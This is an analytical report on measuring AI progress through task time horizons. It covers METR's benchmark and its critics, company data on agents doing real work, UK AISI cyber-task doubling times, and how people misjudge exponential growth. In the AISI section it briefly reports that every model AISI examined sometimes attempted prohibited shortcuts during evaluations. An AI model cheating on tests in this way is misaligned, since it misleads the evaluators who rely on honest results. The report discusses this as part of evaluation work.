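Joel Becker of METR agrees that the estimates are sensitive to the choice of tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes him as saying that adding or removing one task could have changed Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon, then about 14.5 hours, to eight or 20. Running the model again on the same tasks doesn't help much. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that a model's repeated attempts at a task all have the same result in 83% of cases, against about 60% if the attempts were independent.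 The precision of the estimate therefore depends far more on the number of different tasks than on the thousand or so runs.

This distorts the rate of progress more over short periods than long ones. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 4.9 months if Opus 4.6 has a horizon of eight hours and 4.2 months if it has a horizon of 20 hours. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, released two and a half months apart, the same two horizons imply doubling times of 4.3 months and 1.3 months. One task can make an ordinary release look like a sharp acceleration, which is a good reason never to give officials a rate of progress based on the latest two models.

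The post also argues, wrongly, that METR's logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. The curve converts a model's passes and fails into a horizon without using release dates, so if models had stopped improving for a year, the points would have stopped rising. A METR researcher replied that many other curves produce the same trend, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which criticises the curve at length, does not challenge the exponential growth.

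### What the curve can and cannot settle

The curve does cause problems in the middle of the graph, because tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* refits the data to allow for this, and some of the horizons between two and 15 minutes move outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models. The objection is mainly to how the slope is interpreted. Equal steps up the graph are equal multiples of human time, but not necessarily equal gains in ability, and nobody knows whether tasks longer than 30 hours will follow the same pattern.

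Extrapolation is less well supported. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four differently shaped trends to METR's results. All four describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts, so officials can't rely on a good fit to decide which forecast to plan for.

Officials who have heard only that METR's graph is "inflated" are missing the opposite criticism, that it may understate what models can do. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to METR's use of a fixed success rate. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so a model that completes half of the eight-hour tasks may already be doing as well as the people METR timed. Comparing models with people's actual success rates suggests that models will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026–2027, with substantial uncertainty. The weak point of this estimate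 is the contractors' success rate, which METR's pay scheme probably lowered.

### The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview

On 8 May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the graph, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. Alarmed posts spread on social media, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that models still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80% or 95%.

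Marcus is right about the 50% success bar, but the choice of bar affects the level of the trend far more than its slope. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher success rates. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour, about 3.4 doublings below its 50% horizon. At 131 days per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach that 50% level about 14 months later. The real gap may be smaller, because METR's curve tends to make 80% horizons too short, and other reasonable curves up to double them. Someone who needs an AI system to work unattended should certainly ask for the higher success rate, which gives a regulator about one more year before systems reach a given task length.

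Marcus also stresses that the graph covers software tasks, and that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index. This is a strong argument against a sudden leap, especially as METR's measurement was unreliable for tasks of that length. It doesn't show that progress was slow, because the trend was already steep.

Marcus also objects to extrapolating the trend, a mistake he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy". If a 7.5-pound baby kept doubling its weight every four months, it would pass a trillion pounds at age 12. AI progress could slow because of shortages of energy or chips, or because it is difficult to train models on work that a computer can't check. These are fair objections, but they don't establish when a slowdown would happen. Babies' growth slows at a known age, but there is no comparable schedule for AI, and METR's trend had already lasted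 six years. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still described the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly.

### How the caveats disappear

In February 2026, MIT Technology Review published an article on what it called "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) quotes that description and lists some of the ways people interpret the graph. Optimists see proof that machines with general human ability are close, people worried about safety see a coming catastrophe, and chief executives have changed their companies' strategy because AI might replace whole departments. The graph does not measure job losses or the likelihood of an AI takeover.

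Kwa says in the MIT Technology Review article that the graph loses its caveats as it spreads. Sydney Von Arx, a co-author of the original paper, expects the trend to hold. These views are compatible, because Kwa is talking about how people interpret the graph and Von Arx about its slope.

METR bears some of the blame for the missing caveats. In the summary on its website, which Witkin quotes, METR refers to "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" and gives a doubling time of around seven months. It doesn't mention the 50% success rate, and it doesn't say that the tasks are software tasks until the forecast at the end. In November 2026, Newsroom America got the doubling time itself wrong, writing that the original graph showed a doubling every four months, when METR had originally reported seven.

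### When the graph runs out of range

It is easy to see when leading models are near the top of an ordinary benchmark, because their scores bunch together. Lee notes that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 on MMLU, an older general-knowledge test. METR's graph has no maximum score, so a model at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure appears as a high point with a very wide confidence interval. A reader who ignores the interval sees progress speeding up just when the measurement is getting worse.

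METR's warning about readings above 16 hours has a simple cause. Only five of its 228 tasks are that long, as The Decoder reports.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them would be expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. If half of the attempts fail, as they did on the original tasks, three successful attempts would cost about $48,000 before bonuses, and METR would need many such tasks. Few experienced programmers could take a month off work to do one.

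Task length may also stop being a good measure of difficulty. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, by a METR employee, points out that a team can easily divide up a month-long project but can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug. A very long task may therefore be a series of shorter ones. If so, a model that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep going on projects of almost any size, and its time horizon would rise sharply without a matching increase in ability. One of the author's colleagues has suggested measuring tasks instead by the calendar time a large team would need.

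Until better tests exist, an evaluator can report a minimum. Treating 16 hours as an exact measurement would make progress seem to level off, and treating the curve's estimate as exact could make it seem to jump, so neither should be used to calculate a new doubling time. Counts of completed tasks are safer because they don't depend on the curve. For example, Opus 4.6 completed 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably. For Mythos, an evaluator could tell an official: "In May 2026, the best model METR had tested could complete about half of self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. It may be able to complete much longer ones, but METR has too few long tasks to tell."

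## The benchmark trend set against real work in November 2026

Witkin's complaint that METR's tasks are tidier than real work was hard to test until autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Google began to publish some of their records of real work. On 18 November OpenAI published its fullest figures on how its researchers use AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools). METR released a revised test on 20 November, and the next day the technology writer Ramez Naam used the companies' data to argue that METR's graph is badly misleading.

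### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

The update by Kinniment and colleagues adds much longer tasks to METR's test, and the trend continues, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months across the old and new task sets. The lengths of the longest tasks are estimates. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two people on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would cost more than a million dollars.

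METR also added open-ended tasks, which no program can grade. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was the right choice.

This difference affects how models improve as well as how evaluators measure them. Automatic checks make both reinforcement learning and benchmarking easier, so companies train hardest on the kind of work that is easiest to test. A trend measured on that work may not hold elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

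In one of the new tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On the task of designing AI evaluations, Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both results can be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being good enough to use.

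An official who hears only the first result will think models can't do this work at all, and one who hears only the second will think they have just learned to. Neither result gives a rate of progress, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" rank models but can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

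METR's tests of individual models earlier in the year showed the same unevenness. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and saw a substantial improvement over an earlier model, Fable 5.1, but claimed this only for verifiable tasks. It thought the new model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

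Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. According to Newsroom America, he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said a fuller understanding would need much more work. Two open-ended tasks, both chosen for their relevance to AI research, are a small sample of the work that depends on judgement.

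### How the companies measured real work

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) uses data from OpenAI researchers' ordinary sessions with coding agents. OpenAI groups tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain, and its chart of success over time omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Over the six months before the report, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

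Unlike METR's self-contained tasks, a request from an OpenAI researcher may come in the middle of a project, with much of the necessary background in earlier conversations. These requests are more realistic than METR's tasks, but their grading and lengths are less certain.

The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), extended the data to October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports how often agents finished tasks without human help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

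Averages like these hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Both are technical work inside one company, but a single time horizon describes neither well.

Google published its data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document that describes the model and its tests. Naam treats Google's figures as comparable with OpenAI's, but the companies may define a task or a success differently. Comparing their horizons is therefore a poor way to judge which company has the better agents.

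### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam bases his argument on 80% time horizons. For each company's own model, he uses its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate the horizon METR's test would give. The estimate is 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the horizon in Google's.

He then extrapolates the best 80% horizon of any model on 1 September 2026 and gets 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

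The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare each company's agents with the benchmark estimate for its own model. If the internal horizons are the same in both calculations, those estimates are about 6.6 and 6.2 hours. The jump from 33 to 133 therefore comes from comparing OpenAI's agents with a benchmark estimate four times as high as the one for its own model. An official who sees "133 times" in a headline should ask for the ratio based on the company's own model.

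Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from either the METR trend or *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress. This claim matters more to anyone planning a law. If AI performance on real work stays behind the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, or about five doublings, it will reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months, at 3.6 months per doubling. If it is also improving more slowly, that could take many years.

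Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no data from real work when they made their charts. He also credits METR with understanding the gap and trying to close it.

### Does the gap survive the objections?

Naam lists three objections to his argument: the ECI may be the wrong index to convert from, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in his data, and some tasks in the companies' records may be impossible.

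The conversion is rough because it turns scores into hours, and Lewis argues that those scores mainly rank models. But the conversion would have to be wrong by five doublings, or about 32-fold, to account for the whole ratio of 33. ErnestScribbler found a possible 2.3-fold error in METR's horizons, which would only reduce the ratio to 14.

The ratio's denominator has a similar weakness. Both internal horizons fall between two and 30 minutes, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer within that range. If OpenAI's tasks follow the same pattern, a slightly better agent could have a 30-minute horizon instead of a 12-minute one, which would lower the ratio from 33 to 13.

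A lead by Anthropic can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare OpenAI's and Google's models with benchmark estimates for those same models. It could explain part of the larger ratios, but Anthropic's own statements make it unlikely that its agents could reliably do 26.7-hour tasks in ordinary work. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 described the model as far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. The Rundown AI reports the company's estimate that Claude led less than 1% of this work in February and 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. This standard is looser than OpenAI's, and Claude produced some of the ratings.

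Anthropic may have stronger models that it has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that progress looks faster once such models are included. METR's study of Anthropic might have helped settle the question, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The objection about impossible tasks is much stronger than it looks. A researcher may ask an agent to fix an experiment that can't work, or to use data it has no permission to open, and no improvement in the agent would make it succeed. If a fifth of tasks are like this, even a perfect agent scores only 80%.

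OpenAI's published percentages are enough for a rough estimate of the effect. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two-to-four-hour group and the next group are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. METR's logistic curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through the two success rates for a given month. For October, the curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's 12 minutes.

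The curve can be adjusted for impossible tasks by dividing each success rate by the share of tasks that are possible. If 20% are impossible, a success rate of 46% on all tasks is a success rate of $0.46/0.8 = 57.5\%$ on the possible ones. In the table, the impossible share is assumed to be the same for both task lengths and in both months.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Implied doubling time |
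|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 min | 26 min | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 min | 44 min | 6 months |
| 30% | 25 min | 78 min | 4.3 months |

The level of the horizon changes a lot across the rows, but even in the last row, the October horizon is only about a fifth of the 6.6 hours that the benchmark implies. The rate of growth is much less certain. Progress in real work looks about five times slower than METR's trend if no tasks are impossible, but nearly as fast if 30% are.

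The true share of impossible tasks is unknown and probably differs between kinds of work. For checks on training runs, it can't be much above 21%, because agents already succeed at 79% of them. Two data points per month are also too few to fit a curve reliably, and OpenAI's data on shorter tasks would give a better estimate of the 80% horizon. But Naam's claim that growth is dramatically slower can't be supported without an estimate of how many tasks were impossible.

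### Whose hours, and how reliable?

The companies and METR may also base their task times on different kinds of people, which is not one of Naam's three objections. METR's times are for a skilled newcomer, while OpenAI estimates how long a task would take "a human", who could be a newcomer or an employee who knows the code well. If OpenAI's estimate of 12 minutes is for an employee, and newcomers are 5 to 18 times slower, as METR's contractors were on METR's own code, the same task would take a newcomer between 1 and 3.6 hours. The ratio of 33 would then fall to between 2 and 7, before any allowance for impossible tasks.

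The choice of an 80% success rate also favours Naam's conclusion. On the curves just described, with no impossible tasks, the 50% horizon grew from 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents got better mainly at longer tasks they had usually failed, which flattens the curve. Whether that counts as slow progress depends on the job. An 80% success rate is still too low for unattended work on a payroll system, but Lewis points out that any success rate at all could be transformative for a goal such as a scientific breakthrough.

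OpenAI's own statements show how much two descriptions of the same agents can differ. In September the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Three working days are 24 hours, or 120 times Naam's 12 minutes. The company was describing what agents can do under human direction, including their successes on long tasks, while Naam was describing what they do reliably.

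Agents with a short horizon can still be useful. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. However, some of OpenAI's staff complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", or careless machine-written output.

Naam is therefore right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of ordinary employment. OpenAI similarly reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. But Naam's ratios depend too much on definitions to be used to convert one kind of hour into the other, and his data don't show that AI performance on real work is improving dramatically more slowly than on the benchmark.

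### Work without an automatic check

In September, OpenAI counted only tasks for which the classifier could find a clear outcome. If the November figures use the same filter, they mostly describe verifiable work in messy settings, so they don't show the trend for all the work that METR's graph leaves out. Work with no clear outcome is largely missing from both sources, and METR's two open-ended tasks are the most direct evidence about it.

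An official can infer from those tasks that models are weaker at judgement than at programming and that on at least one task they improved within a year. Nobody has measured how fast AI is improving at policy advice, legal judgement or the choice of research projects, so an official has no basis for telling a minister that a doubling time of 3.6 months applies to such work or that progress there is slow.

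The benchmark trend remains useful where success is obvious. An attack on a computer network either gets in or fails, so a regulator concerned with cyberattacks can learn a lot from automatically graded tests. A department that wants to know whether AI can assess asylum claims needs experienced caseworkers to grade the results without knowing which ones came from a model. It then needs to repeat the exercise with later models on comparable cases. This is slow and expensive, and it would produce a few data points rather than a smooth curve.

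An unreliable agent is also less useful when its work can't be checked automatically. A programmer whose agent succeeds 46% of the time can run the tests, keep the code that passes and discard the rest. A caseworker whose agent succeeds equally often has to read every decision closely to find the wrong ones, and may save no time.

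## The UK AI Security Institute's doubling time for cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's technology department, has tested leading AI models since November 2023. It calculated its own trend for cyberattacks, where automatic grading works better than in most fields. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and that the two newest models were ahead of that trend.

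### Hacking exercises on a fixed budget

AISI bases the trend on its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained exercises in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by exploiting a weakness in a target system. The exercises test skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), which are only some of the skills a real attack needs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists 71 tasks in the suite. The longest takes an expert 12 hours.

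AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It calculates each model's time horizon from its success rates, much as METR does, but focuses on the 80% horizon. AISI fits the trend line only to models that were the most capable of their time, so the trend doesn't describe the cheaper models that most people use.

Each model can use at most 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per task, which limits how long it can keep trying. AISI acknowledges that this cap and its simple scaffold make models look weaker than they are, but it keeps the cap because a fixed budget makes results comparable over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, because it needs some failures to fit a curve showing where success drops to 80%.

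Cheating could make models look stronger than they are. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes attempted prohibited shortcuts, so staff read the records of test runs before AISI publishes a result.

### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months at both the 50% and 80% success rates. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (these work through a problem step by step before answering).

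The difference is large over the time it takes to make a rule. Over two years, the two doubling times imply growth of

$$2^{24/8} = 8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{24/4.7} \approx 34$$

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. From that starting point, the horizon would reach about two hours after two years under the older estimate and about nine hours under the newer one. Under the newer estimate, it would reach two hours in about 14 months instead of 24.

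AISI describes the change as an acceleration, but some of it may come from the choice of period. The eight-month figure, first published in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, describes growth from early 2023, while the newer estimate starts in late 2024. If progress sped up during that time, leaving out the slower early years shortens the estimated doubling time. An official should therefore not conclude that AI began to improve almost twice as fast between November and February. The new figure also didn't contradict the December report, which called eight months "an estimated upper bound", meaning that progress was at least that fast.

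In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both performed well above the two trends. If Sonnet 4.5 was typical of the best models of its time, the 4.7-month trend implies an 80% horizon of about 45 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and completed the sixth on every attempt after AISI removed the cap.

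AISI did not calculate a new doubling time from these results, and said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. That was the right decision, because two models are too few to establish a trend and the suite could no longer measure them properly.

### How far to trust the estimate

AISI checked the 4.7-month figure by refitting the trend with one model left out at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is good evidence that no single outlier produced the trend. Even so, this range implies growth of between 28-fold and 58-fold over two years.

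The check can't detect errors in the tasks, because every model took the same ones. If experts overestimated how long the longer tasks take, the trend is too steep whichever model AISI leaves out. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, a weakness it shares with METR.

Six tasks are also too few to establish a success rate. Suppose a model can solve 80% of all eight-hour cyber tasks. It would solve all six of a randomly chosen set about 26% of the time ($0.8^6 \approx 0.26$). A perfect record is therefore consistent with a model that only just reaches 80% on tasks of that length, and also with one that could handle much longer tasks. This is why AISI's error bars for the newest models extend so far upwards.

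Data from other groups suggest a similar pace. AISI applied the 80% success rate to METR's software results and got a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or four months with Mythos Preview included. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts. The study found that cyber horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

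| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Starting from | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 2023 | 8 months | 8 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 50% | 2024 | 5.7 months | 19 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 34 times |
| METR's data, fitted by AISI | Software | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.2 months | 52 times |

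The recent estimates of the doubling time are all between four and six months. They come from different tasks and different human experts, so a mistake in AISI's task lengths is unlikely to explain the whole trend. But all three groups use METR's general method on tasks with clear criteria for success, and they test many of the same models. Their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of work, and the last column shows that their estimates still differ too much for a two-year forecast.

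### Two simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack in many steps. In May 2026 it had only two ranges, too few to estimate a time horizon, so it used them as separate evidence. Both imitate small company networks that nobody is defending, and the model starts with access to the network.

The first range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. This gap is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

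These threshold crossings make it less likely that models had merely become good at short puzzles. They also show a problem with dating progress by product launches, because a model can improve without changing its name. The version of Mythos Preview that solved both ranges was newer and more capable than the one AISI had described in its first report on the model.

### A larger budget makes the trend steeper

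Around the start of July 2026, AISI revisited the token cap in *More compute, more capability*. For models from the previous year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. AISI concludes that the doubling rate depends partly on the budget and is "not a fixed property of frontier cyber progress".

A low token cap affects the doubling time because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. If extra tokens had multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would have stayed the same. The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens a model tends to need for it, so a cap first cuts off the longest tasks, which only the newest models have any chance of solving. About 8% of the tasks in the cyber suite needed at least 10 million tokens.

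A line that is 60% steeper has a doubling time 1.6 times shorter. Dividing the February estimate of 4.7 months by 1.6 gives about 2.9 months, which means growth of nearly 300 times over two years instead of 34. This is only an illustration, because the 60% figure covers a shorter and later period than the 4.7 months. But it shows that the choice of budget can change the estimate more than the choice of models, which moved it by less than a month in AISI's own check.

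A larger token budget also lengthens the time horizon itself. For the best models in the July analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14, which is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the February rate. The two-hour figure looks low given Mythos Preview's perfect record on AISI's longest tasks under the 2.5-million-token cap. Failures on shorter tasks may explain this, since they can greatly reduce an 80% horizon. The change in slope is safer to quote because AISI analysed both budgets in the same way.

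McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, found similar effects outside cybersecurity and recommend reporting a model's performance across a range of budgets. They point out that results at high budgets show what a well-funded attacker could do, while results at low budgets show what people with little money could do. A government worried about hostile states therefore needs a different curve than a government worried about petty criminals. Extra tokens don't always help, though, and on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

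The average also doesn't show that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test. A regulator who cares about one kind of attack therefore can't assume that each new model will be better at it.

### AISI's wording, and the ministers' version

AISI's May post includes a sentence that shows how to read a time horizon correctly. In AISI's set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 should complete 80% of the cyber tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble the ones AISI uses. The sentence is clumsy, but each part helps prevent a misreading. Readers can see from the token limit that the model might do better with more tokens, and from the success rate that it still fails one time in five. The reference to experts makes clear that the 16 minutes are human working time, and the last clause limits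 the result to tasks like AISI's rather than hacking in general.

AISI was similarly careful about the trend, describing its exponential curve as an imperfect model that is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". It also said its evidence could not show how the pace will change, when AI will reach any particular level, or how well models would do against real systems with active defences. Its most general conclusion was that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled "on the order of months, not years". That is vague, but true of every estimate AISI has published, including the eight-month one.

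The post leaves advice on how businesses can protect themselves to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on cyber security, and links to the NCSC's guidance on using AI to find weaknesses in software. This division of labour lets AISI revise a doubling time without anyone having to rewrite the advice. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* had already introduced the two bodies' joint advice on using AI to strengthen systems, detect attacks and respond to them.

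Ministers had used a much shorter version a month earlier. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis wrote that according to AISI "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with eight months previously (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). Their sentence leaves out the success rate and the token cap, and it refers to "capabilities", which have no unit that could double, instead of the length of certain cyber tasks. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December, had been more precise, referring to the duration of "some cyber tasks".

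The four-month figure is also hard to trace. AISI's May post gives a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, and four months appears only for METR's software data with Mythos Preview included. Kendall and Jarvis may have had an internal estimate that counted the new model. A four-month doubling time implies 64-fold growth over two years, nearly twice as much as 4.7 months does. In April, business leaders had no public explanation of the method to check the figure against.

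The loose wording probably did little harm here. Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for the NCSC's warnings, all of which make sense whether the doubling time is four months or eight. The same wording would be a serious problem if someone used it to choose the date a rule takes effect. The letter could have said, "In government tests, the length of hacking tasks that the best AI models can reliably complete has doubled about every five months since late 2024."

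The vaguer wording has lasted better. In June, Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reported a joint warning from the cyber security agencies of the UK, US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years". This is almost AISI's phrase, although the agencies may have arrived at it independently.

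### The next test

By late November 2026, AISI had not published another post devoted to the doubling time. Its next major cyber result was that models had crossed a threshold. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new range with stronger security controls and no deliberate way in, which makes it closer to the defended systems that the May evidence left out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

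AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

AISI reported a "rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026" but gave no doubling time, which can't be calculated from a cyber range that one model never solves and the next always solves. NCSC didn't need a doubling time to tell readers, on the same day, that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026).

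AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure, to last much longer. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models' time horizon slightly more than doubles in that time, so a range that is just beyond the best models when work begins may be too easy by the time it opens.

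## Experiments on how people read exponential growth

An official who hears a doubling time still has to work out how much growth it implies over a few years, and people are bad at this. In an early experiment, published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series that grew exponentially and asked them to continue it by intuition. Their answers were far too low. Psychologists now call this error exponential growth bias.

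Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, restate the 1975 result as a formula. If each number in a series is $e^b$ times the previous one, people continue it as though the multiplier were

$$\alpha e^{\beta b}$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 or slightly more and $\beta$ is typically below 0.2. Take the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the last. Four steps later the true value is about 8,100. Someone with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ would expect about 330. A $\beta$ of 0.2 also makes the doubling time five times too long, so this person would continue a series that doubles every five months as though it doubled every 25.

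Showing people more data doesn't help. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students in Leiden the same rise as three, five or seven numbers, and the students who saw three gave forecasts about three times as high as those who saw seven. Those who saw three were no more sensitive to the rate of growth, but they were more willing to guess a large number. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found much less bias when the numbers went down, though even then only about a quarter of people continued them correctly.

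### Percentages, doubling times and dates

In these early experiments, people had to work out the rate of growth. A briefing can state it, and the COVID-19 epidemic led researchers to test which way of stating it works best. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports the most useful experiment for a briefing. On 25 and 26 March 2020, while Switzerland's universities and most of its shops were closed, 459 students of subjects other than science and mathematics answered questions about an imaginary epidemic without a calculator.

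The epidemic starts with 974 cases. Without countermeasures, it grows by 26% a day, doubling every three days, and reaches about a million cases after 30 days. Countermeasures slow growth to 9% a day, or one doubling every eight days, and the epidemic reaches about 13,000 cases after 30 days. Schonger and Sele divided the students at random into four groups. Two groups read the growth as a percentage and two as a doubling time. Within each pair, one group estimated the number of cases after 30 days and the other estimated how long it would take to reach a million.

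The table gives the share of students who underestimated the growth, or underestimated how much the countermeasures would achieve.

| Growth stated as | Question | Fast growth | Slow growth | Benefit of countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage a day | How many cases? | 90% | 65% | 94% |
| Doubling time | How many cases? | 67% | 41% | 87% |
| Percentage a day | How long? | 42% | 54% | 44% |
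| Doubling time | How long? | 21% | 28% | 36% |

The median student who read "26% a day" expected 15,000 cases after 30 days, when the correct answer was a million. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day, without compounding, gives about 8,600, so this student had hardly allowed for compounding. The median student who read "doubles every three days" expected 256,000, which is a quarter of the correct answer but only two doublings, or six days' growth, short of it.

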